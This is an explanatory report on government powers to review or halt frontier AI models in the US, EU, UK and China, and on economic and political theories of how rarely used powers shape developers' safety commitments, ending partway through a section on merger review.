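# Whether government review powers over frontier AI shape developers' safety commitments

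## Which powers governments hold over frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. Since about 2023, governments have looked for ways to inspect them before public release and, if necessary, keep them off the market. Some of these powers come from laws written for AI, and others from older statutes on exports, procurement and wartime production. Western governments have seldom used any of them against a model. It remains an open question whether developers still do more testing, strengthen security and make more commitments because they know an authority could delay their next release. The answer depends in part on what each authority can do, which is often less than its name suggests and in one case considerably more.

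Review power is the authority to examine a model, or a transaction such as a merger, and then approve it, attach conditions or refuse it. Halt power is the authority to stop a model's development, release or continued availability. A drug regulator has both powers. In much of their work with frontier models, US agencies only examine the models, by agreement with the company, and have no authority to refuse them.

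A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to test, secure, restrict, report on or pause a model. For example, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six technology companies agreed on 3 December, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A frontier safety framework is a longer-term policy, published by a developer, that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. If tests find that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, for instance, the framework sets out what security the company must have before release. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. Anthropic published the first in 2023.

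The timing of a power also matters. Power over training applies while the company is still making the model, power over release when outsiders first get it, and power over access afterwards, when customers already depend on it. Most of the instruments below apply at the later stages.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending government networks and infrastructure against AI-assisted hacking. Section 3 is the part about developers.

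Section 3(a) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Skill at biology or at deceiving users does not make a model "covered".

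Section 3(b) required the same agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners and are not a waiting period before public release, though summaries of the order tend to confuse the two.

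Designation therefore triggers no duty. The order does not require the developer of a covered model to delay, change or withhold it, and section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. However, this disclaimer applies only to "this section", and section 5(a) preserves the authority that other laws grant to agencies. Departments therefore kept any licensing statutes they already had, and the Commerce Department used one ten days after the order was signed.

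The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme will have gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, agencies draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses a classified threshold, and that outsiders get no chance to comment on the criteria. Before the framework existed, the firm also forecast that broad participation could make it a de facto standard of care, which would put informal pressure on companies that stay out. Officials finished the framework in August 2026 and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,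 had not published it by 10 September.

### Export controls

A licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is compulsory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which could apply to an AI model.

Export controls require a licence only when three conditions are met. The regulations must cover the item, which can be a commodity, software or technology. Someone must export it, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a country. And BIS must have imposed a licence requirement, either by putting the item on its control list, by tying the requirement to a destination or use, or by writing to a single company. Such a letter, known as an "is informed" letter, needs no public rulemaking. BIS had previously used these letters for hardware, sending them to the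 chip maker Nvidia about sales to China, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026).

Something can count as an export without leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague on a work visa, the regulations treat this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. A licence requirement for an AI model can therefore cover customers abroad, foreign customers inside the United States and the developer's own foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that an office tool from another company may also give a foreign employee access, without anyone having decided to, if it passes requests to the controlled model in the background.

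BIS first tried to control models through its list. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it added an entry for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. The official abstract in the Federal Register limits the control to certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to King & Spalding, another law firm, the control did not cover closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computational operations. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the wider rule that contained this entry. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS deleted the entry in November 2026.

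Commerce took the other route on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the act, allows Commerce to place temporary controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence where it sees too great a risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

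Neither ground refers to how well a developer has tested its model. The legal trigger is the nature of the technology and the risk posed by who might get it, so a developer with an excellent safety record could still receive such a letter. The second ground also looks narrow for a requirement that covered every foreign person worldwide, but Anthropic did not contest the letter in court.

Whether access to a model is an export at all remains disputed, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that hosted models remain in the United States while their capabilities are available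 worldwide through cloud services. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, considers whether the export is the weights, the act of producing an answer or the capability itself, and finds that the regulations fit all three awkwardly because they were written for discrete transfers.

BIS's earlier position also makes Commerce's reading of the law easier to attack. BIS told the cloud industry that providing computing capacity is not an export, since the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance and notes that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new statutory authority to regulate remote access. The guidance does not settle the matter, because renting out chips is a different service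 from answering questions with a model.

Export controls formally apply to foreigners, but Anthropic responded to them by disabling its models for everybody. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The strength of this power therefore depends partly on the developer's own systems. A company that could sort its users by citizenship would lose only its foreign business. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect nationality data, as Mondaq notes, and if other developers build such checks, the same kind of order will block fewer users.

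Government powers are also limited once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them and a letter to it achieves little. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the episode with the 1990s, when US export rules failed to contain strong encryption because anyone could obtain it from other sources. The article considers AI different because frontier developers mostly keep their models on their own servers and because running one takes a data centre. Both reasons hold less well as open models improve. Licensing weights may also face a constitutional obstacle, since *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

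The November 2026 rule added a different control, on computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) presents this as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. The rule affects training, since developers rent such capacity to train models, but it applies to Chinese developers and gives Washington no new power over training runs at OpenAI or Anthropic.

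### Other federal instruments

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to government orders, allocate scarce materials and collect information from industry. President Biden used the information-collecting power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Of the federal measures described here, the order came closest to supervising how American companies train models, but it gave officials no authority to stop a training run. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. A president could in principle use the allocation power to take computing capacity away from a developer, but none has done so. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it.

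Procurement law lets the defence secretary designate a supplier a supply-chain risk and exclude it from certain military purchases. The Pentagon applied this designation to Anthropic in 2026 in a dispute over limits on military use. A designated company loses government business and perhaps the business of defence contractors, but it can still release models to everyone else.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. If a developer publishes a frontier safety framework and then ignores it, the commission could treat this as deceiving consumers, which would give a voluntary commitment some legal weight. The remedies can be severe. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed from customers' pictures. But the commission acts after the event and must make a case,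 and it has less to enforce against a company that promises little.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the Commerce Department that tests models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provide for access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. CAISI cannot refuse a release, though an agency with the power to halt one could act on what CAISI learns.

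In October 2026 Trump also created a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI*, 2026). A president can use a task force to coordinate the agencies' powers, but he cannot give it statutory powers that Congress has not granted. Proposals pending in Congress in mid-2026 included a bill to require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment.

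### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first state law to require frontier safety frameworks. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

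The law thus makes a developer's safety commitments enforceable for as long as they remain in its framework. The developer may weaken the framework if it publishes the change with a justification. No official approves the framework or the model, so a company may release any model once it has filed the required documents.

New York came closer than California to gaining the power to halt a release, but neither state can block one under these statutes. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on terms that dropped the prohibition and brought it close to California's law. Under those terms, developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1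 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The states' power to regulate AI is insecure. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. Ropes & Gray read both as part of a move to make the federal government the main regulator of frontier AI.

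### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Of the three, the EU has the most explicit power to halt general-purpose models specifically. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a capable tester, but it examines models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to refuse a release. British ministers can block acquisitions of AI companies on national security grounds, but that power covers only who owns a developer.

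China routinely reviews generative AI services before release. Its 2023 interim measures require providers of services that could shape public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, and hundreds of services have gone through the process. Much of the review concerns political content. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so here too the review does not cover training.

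None of these places requires official approval before a training run starts. A developer that trains a model and uses it only on its own premises falls outside nearly every power described here. The exceptions are reporting duties and, if Commerce sends a letter, the deemed-export rule, which could prevent the developer's foreign researchers from accessing the model.

| Power | Legal basis | Trigger | What it can stop | Used by December 2026? |
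|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early government access | Executive Order 14409, s. 3 | Developer volunteers a model | Nothing | Framework finished in August 2026 |
| Export licence for a named model | Export Control Reform Act, s. 4817(b)(1); Export Administration Regulations, s. 744.22(b) | Letter from Commerce citing a national security risk | Access by foreign persons; all access if the developer cannot separate them | Yes, against Anthropic, 12–30 June 2026 |
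| Listed control on model weights | Export Administration Regulations, entry 4E091 | Closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations | Export of weights | Not enforced; deleted November 2026 |
| Chip licences for data centres | Export Administration Regulations, s. 744.24 | Large remote computing supply to companies based in China and certain other countries | Chip supply, and so some training by those companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
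| Defense Production Act | Act of 1950 | Presidential order | In theory, a developer's access to computing capacity | For reporting only, 2023–2025 |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Defence procurement law | Finding that a supplier is a risk | Military purchases | Yes, against Anthropic |
| FTC enforcement | FTC Act, s. 5 | Unfair or deceptive practice | Continued use of a model, by deletion order | Yes, against algorithms of smaller companies |
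| CAISI testing | Agreements with developers | Developer's consent | Nothing | Agreements in place with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| California SB 53 | State statute | Model above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Nothing; fines | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | Large developer of frontier models | Nothing; fines | Not yet in force |
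| EU AI Act | EU regulation | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk | Release and access in the EU | Not yet |
| UK testing | Agreements with developers | Developer's consent | Nothing | Yes, regularly |
| China's generative AI measures | Administrative rules of 2023 | Public service able to shape opinion | Public release and access | Yes, routinely |

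## How a power that is seldom used can change what a firm does

Officials have never used most of the powers in the table to stop a model, but these powers could still have affected developers. As the political scientist Carl Friedrich explained in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), people who expect an authority to object often change their plans in advance, which leaves the authority with nothing to object to. A firm practises anticipatory compliance when it changes its conduct because an authority might act, before the authority does so.

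### The rule of anticipated reactions

Friedrich illustrated the point with the British Foreign Office. Someone once asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a permanent official there, how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had made the office change course. Friedrich thought that Crowe had overlooked most of the influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a possible move, and by judging those reactions correctly they avoided retreats. The same habit could have grave results. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, hesitated to say that Britain would fight alongside France and Russia, because he believed that such a statement would force the cabinet to resign.

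Friedrich then proposed a rule for detecting such influence, and later gave it a chapter in *Man and His Government*. If an observer can trace even one reversed decision to a person or group, that person or group probably influences many other decisions in the same setting. On this reasoning, one visible intervention is evidence about a long period in which nothing seems to happen. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such an intervention in frontier AI.

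Friedrich's rule is easy to abuse, though, because it allows for a great deal of influence even where there is no open conflict. Suppose a developer doubles its safety testing while every agency stays quiet. It may be anticipating a halt, but it may also be worried about lawsuits or customers, or its managers may think the testing is right. The rule is a reason to look for hidden influence, but finding it requires evidence of when the firm learned of the power, what it expected officials to do, and whether it behaved differently from firms outside the power's reach.

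### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

Lawyers arrived at a similar idea by studying divorce. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, argued that divorce law mainly provides a framework in which couples settle their own affairs. Mnookin's follow-up article, *Divorce Bargaining*, notes that the overwhelming majority of divorcing couples never bring a contested issue before a judge. The law therefore mainly affects couples who stay out of court.

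Each spouse compares any offer with what a court would probably order, minus the cost and strain of going to court. A wife who would probably receive half the value of the house in court has little reason to accept a quarter. If legislators change the rule courts apply, private settlements change too, even if the number of trials stays the same.

A developer negotiating with an agency can likewise compare the conditions on offer with the delay that might follow if talks fail. But it has only one example of the US government forcing a frontier model off the market, whereas divorce lawyers can consult thousands of judgments. Unlike divorce judges, the officials who decide whether to halt a model may also be the ones bargaining with its developer. The developer therefore has reason to stay on good terms with them as well as to prepare a good case.

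Political scientists extended the idea to laws that do not exist yet. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied industries that regulated themselves under European environmental policy. "Hierarchy" here means a government's ability to impose binding rules. They concluded that the threat of legislation made industry willing to regulate itself. Firms face this kind of regulatory threat when they see a real chance that a government will make a rule or use a power against them, and it can exist without any statute. Frontier developers have faced first the prospect of new laws and later the use of an old one.

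### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) asked how a regulator should arrange its sanctions so that it seldom needs the harshest. They started from tit-for-tat, a strategy that the political scientist John Scholz had taken from game theory. The regulator cooperates as long as the firm does, punishes the firm if it cheats, and cooperates again once it returns to compliance. Over many rounds, both sides do better this way than by fighting, provided the firm knows that cheating will bring a response.

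Ayres and Braithwaite added a series of increasingly severe sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid because regulators use the lower ones far more often. In their example, the regulator starts with persuasion and, if that fails, sends a warning letter, then imposes civil penalties, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. A firm at any level can see that the next one is worse. Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe the top sanction is, the more cases regulators will settle by persuasion. Braithwaite had made an early version of this claim in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, which used the name "benign big gun" for an agency that has enormous powers and speaks softly.

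The name came from research on 96 Australian regulatory agencies, one group of which had drastic powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, for example, and drug regulators could refuse to allow a product on which a company had spent a fortune. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show how well these agencies achieved their goals. An agency whose power frightens every company into complying would look the same in such a study as one whose power is useless, because both would appear never to use it.

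Milder measures are as important to the theory as the most severe one. An agency that can only revoke a licence has little leverage over most offences, because firms know that revocation would be far out of proportion. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of putting a television station off the air. They also cite Langbein and Kerwin, who showed that a firm may refuse to comply even when compliance costs it less than it gains, because holding out delays the expense and may win concessions. The firm loses this advantage if penalties grow while it delays. Federal officials can invite a frontier AI developer to a voluntary test or, as in June 2026, require a licence for every foreign user of a model, but they have few powers in between that suit a small lapse in safety.

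Ayres and Braithwaite thought that fear explains only some compliance. Executives told Braithwaite that they cared about the law, their reputation and the people their products affected, and he saw some of them take expensive steps when the legal risk was close to zero. Heavy punishment can destroy this good will. In one of the book's examples, a taxpayer thinks of cheating, then of trouble with the tax office, and then of himself as an honest man, without ever calculating the odds. When an auditor later treats an innocent mistake as fraud, the taxpayer stops trying to understand the law and starts trying to win. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, goes further and rejects the benign big gun as a general theory of regulating social action. Its evidence concerns armed struggle, which is very different from software licensing, but it also warns that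 a harsh sanction at the top can be counterproductive.

### Four routes from a threat to a change of conduct

A threat can influence a firm by several routes, and each leaves different evidence.

A firm may adopt a modest standard, alone or with the rest of its industry, in the hope that legislators will lose interest in a strict rule. If the aim is to influence legislators and the people who lobby them, one would expect the firm to make its promises publicly, with many signatories, and close to the date of a hearing or a vote. One would also expect its enthusiasm to fade once the bill has failed.

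A firm preparing for a review has a particular official and product in mind. A drug company designs its trials around what the regulator will accept, years before it applies. Similarly, a developer that expects government testers to probe a model's hacking skills may run similar tests first and fix what it finds. Outsiders may never hear of this work. The work will tend to follow the reviewer's criteria, so preparing for the federal cyber threshold, for example, gives a developer no extra reason to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

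Some firms accept a few conditions early so that they can help write the others. The result may be a mitigation agreement, a set of conditions that a firm accepts so that a reviewer does not block it. Delmas and Terlaak's *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* describes cooperation with regulators as a strategic tool for reducing a firm's regulatory burden. An AI developer might, for instance, offer outside security audits in the hope that officials will drop a fixed waiting period. Judging such a deal requires knowing what the officials wanted at the start as well as what the developer signed.

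Finally, a firm may build the capacity to produce the evidence reviewers ask for by hiring evaluators, setting up secure places to run dangerous tests and keeping better records. This capacity can become a competitive advantage. Delmas and Terlaak note that firms use agreements to develop environmental skills ahead of their competitors, and a developer with a large testing team might come to favour a review that smaller rivals would struggle to pass. The threat of review also strengthens safety staff within the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite cite evidence that corporate safety departments exaggerate a regulator's power to gain authority. The testing capacity probably outlasts the threat, since the staff and equipment remain, although managers can cut the budget.

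A single decision can involve more than one of these motives. A developer that opens its models to government testers while Congress debates a bill may be trying to stop the bill, prepare for it and influence its wording.

### How much a firm will accept to avoid a mandate

The economists Segerson and Miceli modelled this kind of bargain for pollution. In their model, a background threat of legislation induces polluters to sign voluntary agreements (*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, 1997; published in 1998 as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*). The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from their work.

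Let *a* be the amount of protection a firm provides, which is pollution reduction in the original setting and could be the amount of testing before release for an AI developer. Providing it costs the firm *a*² and benefits the public by 20*a*, so each extra unit costs more than the last but adds the same benefit. The regulator cares about the benefit minus the cost, 20*a* − *a*², which is greatest at *a* = 10. Suppose the legislature has a 25% chance of acting and would impose this level if it did.

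Without an agreement, the firm faces a 25% chance of a cost of 10², or 100, so its expected cost is 25. It will therefore sign any agreement that costs 25 or less, which means any level of *a* up to 5.

The regulator compares an agreement with waiting for the legislature. The mandate would produce a net benefit of 200 − 100 = 100, so the expected net benefit of waiting is 25. An agreement is at least as good if 20*a* − *a*² is 25 or more, which requires *a* to be at least 10 − √75, or about 1.34. Any level between 1.34 and 5 leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without an agreement.

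| Chance of legislation (illustrative) | Least the regulator accepts | Most the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.34 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 2.93 | 7.07 |
| 75% | 5.00 | 8.66 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

A greater threat of legislation raises both the highest commitment the firm will accept and the lowest the regulator will accept, because the firm has more reason to avoid the law and the regulator gives up more by settling. Where they settle within that range depends on how they bargain, not on the chance of legislation. When that chance is 25%, a regulator that can make the final offer gets a commitment level of 5 and a net benefit of 75. If the firm makes the final offer, the level is 1.34, which costs the firm less than 2 and leaves the regulator no better off than if it had waited. The same threat can therefore produce commitments that differ by a factor of almost four. A weak commitment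 doesn't prove that the threat was weak, because the firm may have bargained well.

In this example, agreements also provide less protection than the law would require, unless legislation is certain. They may provide more or less protection than waiting would on average. With a 25% chance of a mandate at 10, the average level without an agreement is 2.5. An agreement at 5 doubles that, and one at 1.34 roughly halves it. The regulator might still accept the lower figure because the first units of protection are so cheap compared with the later ones. Segerson and Miceli add that flexibility can make voluntary agreements cheaper to comply with than legislation. If the mandate in the example cost the firm 120 instead of 100, the firm would accept an agreement at any level up to about 5.5 when the chance of a mandate is 25%.

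The model's single scale is probably its least realistic part for AI. A regulator can count tonnes of a pollutant, but there is no agreed unit for the strictness of a frontier safety framework, and the two sides may disagree about whether a promise counts as a 1 or a 5. The model also assumes that both sides know the chance of legislation and that the firm keeps its word.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, models schemes in which a government gives firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. In his model, these schemes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. An agreement might then be a sign that the government has no serious threat to make. A voluntary accord between AI developers and the White House would look much the same from outside whether or not such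 a threat existed.

Some firms may also let others do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint target or face an emissions tax. Each firm would prefer that the others meet the target, but Dawson and Segerson found that a sub-group of firms still has an incentive to take part. In a made-up example, ten firms each face a tax of 22, which they can all avoid if some of them share a total cost of 100. If five join, each pays 20, which is less than the tax. If one of the five left, the other four would have to pay 25 each, so they would let the tax come, and the firm that left would pay 22 too. Each of the five therefore has a reason to stay. A sixth member could leave safely, because the other five would carry on without it. The other five firms in the industry therefore avoid the tax without contributing. Something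 similar could happen if a few well-known AI developers made commitments to hold off a law that would have covered all developers.

### Forestalling a stricter law

Besides bargaining with a regulator, a firm can act alone to discourage people from campaigning for a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares political action to entering a market. A new company enters only if it expects to earn more than it spends on entering, and consumers organise to demand a law only if they expect to gain more than the campaign will cost them. In ordinary models of entry, an established company keeps others out by making entry less rewarding, for example by building enough capacity to win a price war. In the paper's model, the firm deters consumers from campaigning by doing more for them than it otherwise would.

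Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 100 to consumers and that getting it passed would cost them 30, leaving a gain of 70. If the firm voluntarily adopts a standard worth slightly more than 70 to them, they no longer have a reason to campaign. If campaigning cost 60, a standard worth just over 40 would be enough, and if it cost more than 100, the firm would not need to do anything. The easier it is for consumers to organise, the more the firm has to offer. Maxwell and colleagues also report consistent evidence from toxic chemical releases.

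An earlier working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which such self-regulation, if it occurs, makes nobody worse off and somebody better off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. In the example, consumers end up with about 70 whether they campaign or not, and the firm avoids the stricter law. The result depends on consumers knowing what the voluntary standard is worth. If they overrate it, they may give up a valuable law for very little. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* gives some grounds for concern, since relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials in its experiments from seeking stricter rules. AI safety commitments are technical, and few members of the public can tell whether a commitment requires much of a developer.

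### The five premises

These theories support a general argument about halt powers over frontier AI. It has five premises:

1. Firms believe that officials will use the power if they misbehave.
2. Whether officials use it depends on the firm's own safety conduct.
3. A halt would cost the firm more than the commitment does.
4. The authority can observe the firm's conduct.
5. The firm cannot escape the power in some other way.

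If all five premises are true, a firm that cares only about profit will make safety commitments, and keep them, before officials use the power. A firm whose managers value safety for its own sake may do the same even if none of the premises is true, so it is hard to test the argument by counting commitments. Each premise is open to objection.

Firms may not believe that the government will use so drastic a power, as with the regulator that can only revoke licences. Halting a leading American model also hurts its customers and may help foreign competitors. Ayres and Braithwaite would answer that a firm's beliefs matter more than the agency's real strength. They cite Keith Hawkins's study of British water inspectors, who secured compliance by making prosecution seem inevitable and unpleasant, although the fines were tiny. But an agency can lose this reputation the first time a firm challenges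 it and wins. No judge has yet ruled on Commerce's reading of its powers in the June letter, and a defeat would weaken every later threat of the same type. Even a credible threat may not be enough. Niclas Meyer describes a case in European freight transport in which the industry found the Commission's threat to legislate very credible, but the threat did not have the desired effect.

Officials may use the power for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute, a quarrel over military contracts or dislike of a company's politics. If good conduct does not lower the risk of a halt, the power gives a profit-seeking firm no reason to spend money on safety.

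To such a firm, a commitment is worth the fall in the probability of a halt multiplied by the cost of the halt. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt would cost a developer $500 million and that a programme of outside testing would reduce the probability of a halt from 10% to 4%. The programme is worth 0.06 × $500 million, or $30 million, so the developer should pay for it only if it costs less than that. If the probability stays at 10% whatever the developer does, the programme is worth nothing to the firm.

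Making the threat bigger does not solve this problem. If a government doubled the probability of a halt to 20%, the programme would still be worth nothing to the developer unless it changed that probability. Good conduct could even backfire. If showing a model to government testers raised the probability of a halt from 10% to 12%, because they might find something alarming, the developer's expected losses would rise by $10 million. It would then be better off avoiding voluntary testing, however safe it believed its model to be.

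The Segerson and Miceli example implicitly assumes full contingency, because a firm that signs no longer faces any risk of legislation. If signing only reduces the risk from 25% to 15%, the firm saves an expected cost of 10, and the most it will accept falls from 5 to about 3.2.

One voluntary pollution programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency promised to be "enforcement neutral" (Innes and Sam 2008). Firms that joined would get no relief from normal enforcement attention, and firms that stayed out would get no special scrutiny. A later programme at the same agency rewarded its members with benefits such as less frequent reporting and faster permit reviews. In terms of the formula, only the later programme openly offered firms a regulatory return on good conduct. Even when an agency promises neutrality, however, firms may suspect that inspectors will go easier on volunteers.

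In the example, a halt would cost the developer $500 million, but by the formula the developer would pay only up to $30 million for a commitment that addresses this risk. A developer will therefore readily make cheap promises but may refuse expensive ones, such as delaying every release by several months while competitors catch up, even when a halt would be very damaging. If the argument is right, developers will make many inexpensive commitments and few costly ones. A developer could be willing to pay more for a testing team that serves many models, because it can spread the cost over several releases. It could also pay more if a halt would do lasting harm, for instance if business customers would decide that they cannot rely on a model that might disappear.

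A developer knows far more about its models than any reviewer does. If officials can see the published framework but not the security of the servers, a firm that wants to please them will spend its money on the framework. Reviewers can get help from the firm's own staff. Braithwaite watched safety directors at coal mines take the inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask the inspector to insist on it. Engineers at an AI company might do the same if someone from the government visits and they trust that person to protect them. If a developer never volunteers its models for testing, its engineers have little opportunity to do this.

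Even a credible threat has less influence on a firm that can avoid its effects. A developer might publish a model's weights, keep its best systems for internal use, move some of its work abroad or lobby to have the power repealed. Each option has drawbacks. For example, publishing the weights gives the product away, and a company that depends on American customers and data centres cannot easily leave. Developers may be more tempted by milder measures, such as checking users' nationality. If such checks reduced the cost of an export-control halt from $500 million to $100 million in the example, the same outside testing programme would be worth only $6 million to the developer.

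## Evidence from merger, investment and drug review

Governments have reviewed mergers, foreign investments and drug trials for decades, and they refuse only a small share of companies' proposals. If the power to halt something changes conduct before officials use it, as the five premises imply, the thousands of past cases should show signs of this.

A low refusal rate can mean either that a review power deters harmful plans or that the agency reviews them poorly. Suppose two agencies each receive 100 applications a year and refuse two harmful ones. Companies take the first agency seriously and drop another 30 harmful plans a year before applying. The second agency is careless and approves 30 harmful plans a year. If the legislature abolished both agencies, companies would go ahead with 32 more harmful plans a year in the first case but only two more in the second. Telling the two cases apart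 requires a change in which plans the agency can review, such as the one in American merger control in 2001.

### Merger control

Before 1976, American companies could complete a merger before officials had time to examine it, and courts often would not break up the merged company afterwards. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, describes how El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 addressed this by requiring companies to report larger mergers in advance.

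The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* explains the merger review procedure. The buyer and seller both file forms with the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then usually wait 30 days. If either agency wants more information, it issues a "second request" for documents and data, which extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have complied. The agency can then go to court to stop the merger, and if it does nothing, the companies may go ahead.

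Companies reported 2,006 transactions in the year to September 2025. The agencies opened initial investigations into about 9.7% of those they had authority to pursue and issued 41 second requests, a rate of 2.1%. Over the past ten years, that rate has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%. The agencies took enforcement action against 18 transactions, including two that companies had not reported under the act. Five of the 18 went to litigation and five settled without a contested lawsuit. Companies abandoned four deals before any lawsuit and restructured another four after the Antitrust Division raised concerns.

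In almost half of these cases, the companies gave way without a lawsuit or a formal settlement. An agency may also win concessions even when it loses in court. The FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR, which owned the medical device coatings maker Biocoat, from buying Biocoat's competitor Surmodics. The court ruled against the FTC, but by then the lawsuit had led the companies to sell part of Biocoat's business. Other concessions may be hidden from outsiders, since the agencies publicise relatively few outcomes of second requests, according to the law firm Akin.

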